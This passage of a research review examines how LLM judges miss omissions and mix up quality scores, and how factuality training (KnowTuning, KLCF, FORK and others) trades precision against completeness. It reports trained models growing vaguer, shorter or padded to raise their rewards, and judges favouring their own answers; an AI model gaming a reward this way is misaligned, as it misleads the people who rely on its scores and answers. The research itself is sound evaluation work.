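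Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are hard to detect because the judge has no text to check. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not make detection good enough to use. Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note helped, but most notes with omissions still went undetected. One version caught 25% of them and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the good notes. A cheaper version, which did everything in a single call, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

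Judges of answers to knowledge questions may be even worse at catching omissions than these judges were, since they usually have no transcript from which to list what an answer should include. Doctors may not have this weakness, as Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors.

The experiment also shows that deleting a sentence does not always delete the fact, because 32% of the facts in the corrected notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed inspection. Most of the rest failed because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A judge may therefore be right not to change its score after a deletion, which could explain some of GPT-3.5's weak reaction to deleted sentences.

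### One internal signal for "good" and "true"

Spillover would be easier to explain if a model used the same internal signal to judge different qualities. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found some evidence of such a signal in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 175 statements of opinion, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and recorded its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. They called the direction in which the activations varied most the judgment axis. A statement's position along this axis had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decision.

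Next they asked the model whether simple claims about alphabetical order were right or wrong, and found the main direction of variation in the same way. The claims' positions along this axis and the earlier one, found from opinions, had a correlation of 0.995. The opinion axis therefore separated true claims from false ones almost exactly as well as the factual axis did.

The correlation between the directions of the axes themselves was lower, at 0.64. For Llama 3.1 8B, another of the eight models tested, the correlation was 0.74 for the positions and 0.38 for the directions.

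To see whether the judgment axis affects reasoning, Lu and colleagues changed the activations while the model worked on an answer:

$$h \leftarrow h + aV$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations at one layer, $V$ is the judgment axis, and $a$ sets the strength and direction of the push. The researchers asked the model 30 factual yes-or-no questions and had it reason before answering. Another model, DeepSeek R1, graded the reasoning for factual correctness and, separately, for logical consistency.

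Pushing the model toward the wrong answer often produced false reasoning that fitted that answer. In a similar test on alphabetical order, the model generated the explanation that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". On the factual questions, the strongest push multiplied the odds of false but consistent reasoning, relative to sound reasoning, by about 19. It multiplied the odds of true reasoning that contradicted the answer by about 15, and of reasoning that was both false and inconsistent by about 18, so it damaged logic as well as factual accuracy.

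If a judge relied on one such signal, its scores for truth and logic would rise and fall together, and a false but well-argued answer would get low marks for both. Lu and colleagues did not test this, but their grading method is evidence that a judge can distinguish truth from logic. DeepSeek R1's chance-corrected agreement with experts was 0.87 on factual correctness, 0.83 on logical consistency and 0.62 on how well organised the reasoning was.

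The conditions were favourable, however. The prompt told the judge to ignore the other qualities, and "logical consistency" meant only that the reasoning supported the final answer. The comparison also left out cases where the experts disagreed. A shared signal may make spillover more likely, but separate scores are evidently still possible.

### How well do people separate the qualities?

People are good at telling the failures apart when researchers damage the text deliberately and define each quality in detail. Hu and colleagues asked 40 annotators which qualities each kind of damage should affect. With the most detailed definitions, the annotators' judgments matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

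Ordinary answers are harder to grade. In the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, raters agreed far more about completeness than about logic, and their agreement on factual correctness fell in between, at 0.31. A more experienced team graded 210 of the answers, and its scores correlated with the first team's at 0.47 for completeness, 0.37 for correctness and 0.23 for logic. Most of the answers got top marks, so these figures don't show that people can't recognise a badly structured answer.

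Human raters also let their judgment of one quality affect their scores for others. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how strongly a rater's scores for different qualities of an essay moved together, beyond what the essay's quality explained. On one set of essays, the median for LLM judges was 0.19, while trained human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.47. On a second set, the LLM median was 0.37 and the human range was 0.53 to 0.59. An earlier comparison in the same study had suggested that LLM judges were worse than people, so Sunkavalli treats the question of which is worse as open.

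A judge can agree closely with people without detecting the qualities they care about. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive LLM judges with human ratings of answers to questions from Reddit. The judges matched the ratings 65% to 72% of the time. A baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer, and none of its text, matched them 68% of the time. None of the judges was significantly better than this baseline.

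### Which qualities decide people's preferences?

The largest study of preferences between long answers found that coherence and completeness mattered most. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between pairs of answers, mostly from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. They scored both answers in a sample of 5,074 pairs on nine qualities, then fitted a logistic regression that weighted each quality by how well differences in its score predicted which answer people preferred.

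| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

The regression predicted people's choices 68% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 69%. Giving GPT-4o definitions of the nine qualities raised its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

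Factuality can have a low weight even if people care about truth, because someone reading a Reddit thread often can't tell which answer is false. Experts can tell, and when Xu and colleagues asked experts in 2023 to explain their choices, the experts mentioned factuality more than any other quality.

Spillover may also distort the weights. An LLM judge scored coherence, completeness, relevance and fluency, so its coherence score may partly measure how good the answer seemed overall. Relevance had a negative weight, although people are unlikely to prefer irrelevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers got high relevance scores but lost the comparison. The weight may also be negative because relevance overlaps with coherence and completeness, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. The study is good evidence that votes for the better answer are a poor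 test of factual accuracy, but its ranking of the other qualities is less certain.

### Length, position and self-preference

Some features of a comparison can affect a judge's verdict without affecting the quality of the answers. Jahan and colleagues measured how much length and position affected the verdicts of three judges. They also counted how often a judge's preferences formed a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

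| Judge | Chose the longer answer when it disagreed with people | Change in accuracy when the answers swapped places | Circular preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% (248 of 419) | +0.5 points | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% (248 of 432) | −2.0 points | 15.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54% (232 of 431) | −1.7 points | 12.2% |

The length figures suggest a modest bias towards longer answers but don't prove one, because most random mistakes would favour the longer answer if people usually preferred the shorter one. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association practically disappeared once the researchers took human scores into account, because the longer answers in their data were better.

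Researchers can control for length by including it in the statistical analysis, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did, or by comparing answers of similar length. This is suitable for comparing factual precision or order, but it can hide a real difference in completeness, since a short answer may be worse because it leaves things out.

The small change in accuracy in the table understates the effect of position. If swapping the answers makes ten correct verdicts wrong and ten wrong verdicts correct, accuracy stays the same. The usual remedy is to count only verdicts that stay the same after the swap, as Zhao and colleagues did. Scoring each answer on its own avoids the problem.

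Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge may rate its own answers highly simply because they are good. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore compared the judges' scores with human scores for the same answers. Leaving out some adjustments, their model is

$$\text{judge's score} = \delta + \beta S + \gamma\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}]$$

Here $S$ is the human score, $\delta$ reflects how generous the judge is overall, and $\beta$ measures how closely its scores follow the human scores. Each term in brackets is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers and $\lambda$ is the bonus it gives answers from other models in its family.

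GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers by roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This bias is small, but it is about the size of the gap between the two models' scores, so it could determine which of them ranks higher. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bias was larger for factual correctness than for other qualities. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, especially on faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families.

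A tester who has human scores for a sample of answers can estimate these bonuses and subtract them. When there are no human scores, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several model families. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) notes that a GPT judge may overlook a clinical error because GPT models tend to make the same mistake, and a mixed panel should help with this too.

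A panel of judges cannot remove mistakes that all its members share. On the Reddit answers, Rao and Callison-Burch found that agreement averaged 0.70 between judges from different companies, including one judge that returns only probabilities, and 0.46 between those judges and the human ratings. Clearer instructions may not help either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made judges agree more with one another but not with people.

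### When is one judge enough?

One judge scoring answers on several scales is good enough for a rough overall ranking, or for choosing which answers deserve a closer look, but those scores can't establish that one quality improved while another stayed the same. Showing that a new training method reduces omissions without adding errors requires separate measures of recall and precision. Supporting a claim about order requires a separate comparison of how the answers are arranged.

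If a judge has to score all the qualities, asking about each one in a separate call is safer. In a follow-up test on essays, Sunkavalli found that this cut median spillover from 0.31 to 0.16 and reduced it for five of six judges. Separate calls do not guarantee accurate scores, though. Rao and Callison-Burch tried both separate and combined calls, and with either method their judges still agreed more with one another than with people.

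The judge should also stay the same throughout a comparison. In Sunkavalli's study, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 as the judge lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000, which could easily be mistaken for a decline in essay quality. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of the five version changes tested.

Before relying on a judge, testers can check it by deleting, falsifying and shuffling claims in a few good answers, much as Lyu and colleagues did to create training data. The amount of damage should be similar each time, and a deleted fact shouldn't appear anywhere else in the answer. The shuffled answers should be explanations or instructions, where order matters. If shuffling doesn't lower the judge's score for order, that score can't support conclusions about logical structure.

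## Can each failure be repaired without worsening the others?

Training can reduce factual errors and omissions at the same time, but usually only if it rewards both accuracy and coverage. Rewarding accuracy alone tends to make answers shorter or vaguer, while rewarding coverage alone adds false and unnecessary material. Few researchers have checked how any of this training affects logical structure.

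### How KnowTuning works

Lyu and colleagues designed KnowTuning in 2024 to repair all three failures together. It adds a second round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then a round of direct preference optimization (DPO).

The extra SFT concentrates on claims that the model finds improbable. GPT-3.5 Turbo splits each example answer into atomic claims, and the fine-tuned model then computes a perplexity for each claim. For a claim $k$ with $n$ tokens and a question $q$, this is

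$$\text{PPL}(k) = \left(\prod_{m=1}^{n} \frac{1}{P(k_m \mid k_{<m},\, q)}\right)^{1/n}$$

In an example from Lyu and colleagues, the question is what an apple is. The claim that an apple is an edible fruit has a perplexity of about 19. The claim that people cultivate apple trees worldwide has a perplexity of about 31, which means the model gives a typical token in it a probability of about 1 in 31. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a new question and answer about the half of the claims with the highest perplexity, and the model then trains on both the original and new pairs.

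UNIT and Recall Rewrite do the opposite and remove unfamiliar claims from the training answers, because learning them can cause errors. Yet when Lyu and colleagues left out KnowTuning's step, GPT-4 rated the answers as less factual. The results may be compatible because SFT lasted only three epochs, and a claim can have a high perplexity due to its wording even if the model knows the fact.

For the DPO stage, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites all the claims in an example answer as fluent prose. This rewrite is the better answer in three pairs. The worse answers are the same claims joined end to end, with half of them deleted, all of them falsified, or their order shuffled. With 4,000 training questions, this makes about 12,000 pairs. If $a_w$ is the better answer, $a_l$ the worse one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ a frozen copy from the start of DPO, the loss for each pair is

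$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_w \mid q)}{\pi_0(a_w \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_l \mid q)}{\pi_0(a_l \mid q)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. KnowTuning also adds the ordinary SFT loss on the better answers, with a weight of 0.2.

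### Did KnowTuning improve all three qualities?

Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2 base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used general questions from Dolly, a dataset written by thousands of people, and medical questions from MedQuAD, which draws on 12 US National Institutes of Health websites. Each test set had 200 questions. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers with a reference answer and scored each answer from 1 to 10 on completeness, factuality and logicality. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time.

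KnowTuning beat ordinary SFT on all three qualities. For the 7B model on Dolly, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 62.5 percentage points for completeness, 20.5 for factuality and 35 for logicality.

The strongest competing method was FactTune (Tian and colleagues, 2023), which Lyu and colleagues re-ran. FactTune takes several candidate answers to a question, measures the share of correct claims in each, and uses DPO to favour answers with a higher share. Human graders also compared KnowTuning with FactTune. The graders of the medical answers had undergraduate medical degrees, and all graders could consult Wikipedia. The table shows KnowTuning's margin over FactTune for the 7B model, in percentage points.

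| Questions and grader | Completeness | Factuality | Logicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, GPT-4 | +39 | +13 | +18.5 |
| Dolly, people | +34 | +14.5 | +17 |
| MedQuAD, GPT-4 | +69.5 | +17.5 | +32.5 |
| MedQuAD, people | +55 | +23 | +27 |

People and GPT-4 agree closely here. But each grader judged all three qualities together, so an answer could have won on factuality or logicality because it was more complete. Counting claims avoids some of this problem. The next table gives average counts per answer for the 7B models on MedQuAD.

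| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.5 | 3.4 | 65.7% |
| SFT | 16.1 | 1.7 | 90.3% |
| FactTune | 12.8 | 0.8 | 93.9% |
| KnowTuning | 18.0 | 1.0 | 94.9% |

FactTune halved the number of incorrect claims, but its answers lost more than three correct claims for every incorrect one they avoided. Rewarding the share of claims that are correct encourages a model to leave out less certain claims, including many that are correct. Suppose a model can make five claims that are each 99% likely to be true and five that are each 70% likely. If it makes all ten, 84.5% of them will be correct on average. Leaving out the less certain five raises that share to 99% but loses 3.5 correct claims on average.

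On MedQuAD, KnowTuning improved both coverage and accuracy, with more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones than SFT. The result on Dolly is less clear. Correct claims per answer rose from 7.8 with SFT to 14.4, and the share of claims that were correct rose from 80.8% to 85.9%, but incorrect claims also rose, from 1.9 to 2.4 per answer. FactTune did not make answers less complete on Dolly, with 11.3 correct claims per answer compared with 7.8 for SFT.

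The counts depend on the dataset's reference answers, because GPT-3.5 Turbo checked claims against those rather than search results. It may have rejected true claims that a reference answer omitted. KnowTuning trains on rewrites of example answers from the same dataset, so the facts it includes may be closer to those in the references for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

### Did each kind of pair repair its own failure?

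For the 7B model on Dolly, Lyu and colleagues also left out one part of the training at a time and had GPT-4 compare each result with full KnowTuning. The table gives wins minus losses for each reduced version, in percentage points.

| Left out of training | Completeness | Factuality | Logicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with deleted claims | **−32** | −5.5 | −17.5 |
| Pairs with falsified claims | −25.5 | **−12.5** | −15.5 |
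| Pairs with shuffled claims | −21.5 | −3 | **−21** |
| All three kinds of pair | −71 | −16 | −28.5 |
| Extra SFT on improbable claims | −15 | −10.5 | −13.5 |

Of the three kinds of pair, leaving out the kind meant for a quality always hurt that quality most. If the kinds were interchangeable and the results for the three qualities were independent, this pattern would appear by chance about one time in 27. But with 200 questions, each gap has a standard error of roughly four to six points, so the difference between −21 and −17.5 for logicality is weak evidence on its own.

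The other qualities also fell each time. The clearest case was leaving out the shuffled pairs, which lowered completeness by 21.5 points even though both answers in such a pair contain the same facts and so don't directly teach the model which facts to include.

One possible reason is that the two answers in each pair differ in style. The better answer is always a fluent rewrite, while the worse one is a string of short claims such as "An apple is an edible fruit. An apple is produced by an apple tree." The model can favour the better answer for its fluency without learning anything about missing, false or badly ordered content. Training on any of the three kinds of pair may therefore make the model more fluent, which could raise GPT-4's scores for every quality.

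Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because a model that learned only fluency from the pairs should have learned it nearly as well from two kinds as from all three. But leaving out one kind also removed a third of the pairs, so the model had less training. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of pairs constant and join claims end to end in the better answers too. Any remaining difference between the rows would then come from the deleting, falsifying or shuffling.

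### Is a trade-off unavoidable?

Human experts show that an answer can be both complete and accurate. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* included answers written by clinicians alongside those from Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM, and other clinicians graded them all. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* reports these rates:

| Answers from | Important content missing | Inappropriate or incorrect content |
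|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | 47.2% | 16.1% |
| Med-PaLM | 15.1% | 18.7% |
| Clinicians | 11.1% | 1.4% |

After prompt tuning in 2022, Med-PaLM's answers had missing content almost as rarely as clinicians' answers did, with a gap of within four percentage points. However, they were still about 13 times as likely as the clinicians' answers to include something wrong.

SFT can also have the opposite effect, making answers more accurate but less complete. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model Qwen2.5 14B with a version fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On LongFact, the fine-tuned version had higher precision than the base model (76.0% against 68.5%) but lower recall (40.3% against 61.4%), measured against a target of 64 supported claims. The base model's prompt included ten worked examples, which may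 have encouraged longer answers, so SFT may not account for the whole difference.

### What happens when training rewards only accuracy?

Most recent methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, software scores each one, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The scoring formula, called the reward, therefore determines which failures the model learns to avoid.

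Li and colleagues developed a reward, KLCF, with three parts that they could weight separately. They sampled eight answers per question from the base model and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Software then removed duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims, and the rest became a checklist. The coverage part is the share of the checklist that an answer states correctly. The consistency part considers only the checklist facts that the answer mentions and measures the share it gets right. The truthfulness part comes from a small model that estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true.

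Li and colleagues then trained the Qwen base model without SFT, using different weights. The table gives results on LongWiki, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia articles, where recall is measured against a target of 32 supported claims. The last column shows how often an LLM judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's on LongFact.

| Weights: coverage, consistency, truthfulness | Recall | Precision | Answers preferred |
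|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.1% | 43.5% | n/a |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 69.5% | 49.0% | 96.4% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 43.4% | 67.9% | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |

In the results of Li and colleagues, raising the weight on truthfulness from zero to a half added 13 points of precision and left recall unchanged. Recall fell sharply only in the two versions that gave coverage no weight. Even a modest reward for coverage therefore seems to prevent most of the loss, although they describe recall as falling steadily as truthfulness gains weight.

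The checklist contains only facts that the base model had stated at least once, so any gain in coverage comes from knowledge the model already had. This supports the idea that models leave out facts they can recall. The method cannot repair omissions caused by missing knowledge.

A reward can also treat accuracy as all or nothing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an answer 1 if a check against retrieved documents finds no errors and 0 if it finds any. The training also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, much as self-distillation does. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, a starting model $\pi_0$ and a reward $r$, the ideal result of this kind of training is

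$$\pi^*(y \mid q) \propto \pi_0(y \mid q)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Training raises the probability of every error-free answer by the same factor, whether the answer is brief or detailed, but detailed answers have more chances to contain an error. Suppose a model writes 3-claim and 20-claim answers equally often, and each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true. About 86% of the short answers are free of errors, compared with 36% of the long ones. If the penalty is weak enough for the reward to eliminate nearly all answers with errors, the share of long answers drops from 50% to about 29%.

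A model can also become more accurate by being vague. "She worked in several European countries" is much harder to get wrong than a list of cities and dates. For *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), two annotators rated how detailed biographies of 100 people were, without considering whether the details were true. The biographies from a Mistral model trained for factuality still had some detail but were vaguer than the baseline's. Readers learn less from vaguer biographies, but the vagueness would not lower the model's factual precision.

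### What happens when training rewards only coverage?

Rewarding coverage alone causes the opposite problem. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, on medical questions with rubrics. The reward in this kind of training is usually the weighted share of the rubric that an answer satisfies. This measures recall, so an answer isn't penalized for false or unnecessary sentences unless the rubric mentions them.

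Their alternative, FORK, also measures precision. It splits an answer into units of about a sentence and counts a unit only if it is both correct and necessary. Each rubric item is worth one point, split equally among the units that address it. If four sentences all explain that vitamin C cures scurvy, each gets a quarter of a point. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit across all items reaches a threshold set by an LLM judge, so repetition can lower an answer's precision.

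FORK combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the two count equally, and a higher $\beta$ gives recall more weight. The table shows the results with $\beta = 1$, graded by GPT-5.4. The last column gives the share of comparisons won against the starting model.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Relative length | Answers preferred |
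|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | n/a |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with accuracy and necessity added to the rubric | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

Coverage-only training raised recall by 13 points, but the answers became nearly four times as long and precision fell by 21 points. The judge almost always preferred the starting model. Adding two general items to the rubric, one for accuracy and one for necessity, made little difference, probably because the many specific items outweighed them. FORK kept most of the gain in recall and raised precision above its starting level. With $\beta = 1.25$, recall was 35.8%, the same as with coverage alone, and precision was 49.0%.

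When Ryu and colleagues combined precision and recall in the reward using a plain average instead of $F_1$, recall dropped from 32.5% to 26.2%, while precision rose by only two points. A plain average lets a model make up for poor recall with high precision. For example, an answer with 90% precision and 10% recall has an average of 50% but an $F_1$ of only 18%.

Precision here is stricter than factual precision because true but unnecessary sentences lower it. The LLM judge, GPT-5.4, scores accuracy without search results. It is much stronger than the ChatGPT that accepted too many claims under the same conditions in 2023, but it may still miss errors that it shares with the trained model.

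### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Rewarding a model for the number of true claims it makes is another way to discourage short answers, but it also encourages padding. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) saw this in an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, when their model answered a question about an immigration attorney mostly with general facts about immigration law.

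Their reward therefore has a term for relevance. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which evidence supports $S$, it is

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the starting model's answer}]$$

The terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights of the last two. An LLM judge decides whether the answer is better. Chen and colleagues first applied SFT to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the most accurate of ten of its own answers to each question. SFT alone raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. They then applied reinforcement learning with different versions of the reward. The table shows averages over six tests.

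| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

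The version with the highest precision had the least preferred answers, because it added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Chen and colleagues chose the version whose reward combined precision and relevance as their main one. It made half as many unsupported claims as the starting model and 23% more supported ones, and the judge preferred its answers slightly more often than the starting model's.

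That version has no separate term for detail, yet its answers became more detailed. One reason may be the 1 added to the denominator of the precision term. An answer with one supported claim and no others scores $1/2$, while an answer with 19 supported claims and no others scores $19/20$. Amatya and colleagues point out that this rewards longer answers when precision stays the same.

DPO did almost as well on precision, at 67.8%, with 25.7 supported claims per answer, but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. This happened even though Chen and colleagues had restricted the pairs to answers within about 10% of each other in length. The more accurate answer is often the shorter one, so without this restriction DPO might have taught the model just to write less.

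### Do the gains hold up?

Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of the five factuality training methods they tried, including the one by Chen and colleagues. Their version of that method raised precision on biographies only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. On more general questions, precision rose from 61.9% to 64.7% and supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1. These small changes look like the old trade-off between precision and the number of supported claims. But Amatya and colleagues trained for only a tenth of the published number of steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so their results can't show that the full method fails.

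The reproduction also confirms that relevance is hard to reward. The score still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because the precision term outweighed the relevance term. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that wrote long answers. The reward therefore did not prevent padding, but it did not clearly increase it either.

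FLAME, in which the model writes some of its own training answers, shows a related drawback. Its developers reported that it improved factual accuracy without making answers less helpful. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy improved again, but a judge preferred FLAME's answers to the comparison model's only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original experiment. They had to replace the judge and some of the reward models, which could explain part of the difference.

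### Can a model drop only the claims it doubts?

An alternative to changing the reward is to teach a model to mark its own doubtful claims and leave them out. *Only Say What You Know* does this with reasoning models. VeriScore checks each reasoning step, and software labels it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps. SFT on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers teaches the model to label its own steps and leave facts from unreliable ones out of its answer.

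The labelling method raised the average F1@K of Llama 3.1 8B over five tests from 61.5 to 71.8. Reinforcement learning reached 68.0 with a reward like the one Chen and colleagues used, and 68.1 with the all-or-nothing reward. A version trained to refuse when it was likely to be wrong scored only 24.2, because a refusal discards correct claims along with incorrect ones. On Qwen3 8B, the labelling method raised the score from 65.6 to 69.1, while neither reward changed it by more than half a point.

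Changing unreliable labels to reliable ones partway through made the answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. This is good evidence that the labels affect what the model includes in its answers.

It is less clear how many correct facts the method loses. The Qwen3 models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter. F1@K includes recall, so its rise suggests that most of the lost text was expendable. But recall is measured against a target $K$ that depends on how much the other models write, so an answer can lose correct facts without losing recall. Chen and colleagues report the number of supported claims directly to avoid this problem.

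*Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets the user choose how strict the model should be. Its training answers omit the least certain details, and only as many as each level of strictness requires. The trained model gave more informative answers than the baselines at the same level of factual accuracy. At the strictest level, 23.6% of its answers contained only verified facts, compared with none of the baselines' answers. There is still a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, but it is smaller than for the baselines.

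### What happens to logical structure?

Removing doubtful claims can leave a gap in an explanation, as removing the link between vitamin C and collagen would in the scurvy answer. To limit this damage, *Only Say What You Know* instructs GPT-5 to preserve the order of the original answer when rewriting it, and allows it to keep sentences without checkable facts if they help make the answer coherent. In a separate test on general chatbot questions, a judge that considered fluency, coherence and accuracy preferred the trained models' answers in most cases.

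The newer rewards give structure little or no direct weight. FORK discards transitions and headings before it scores an answer. KLCF includes a general reward for readable, well-liked answers, but with a weight of only 0.1. In the reward used by Chen and colleagues, shuffling an answer leaves $S$ and $T$ the same, so only the comparison with the starting model's answer could penalise bad order. KnowTuning is the only one of these methods that trains directly on examples of bad order, but its better answers also differ from the shuffled ones in fluency.
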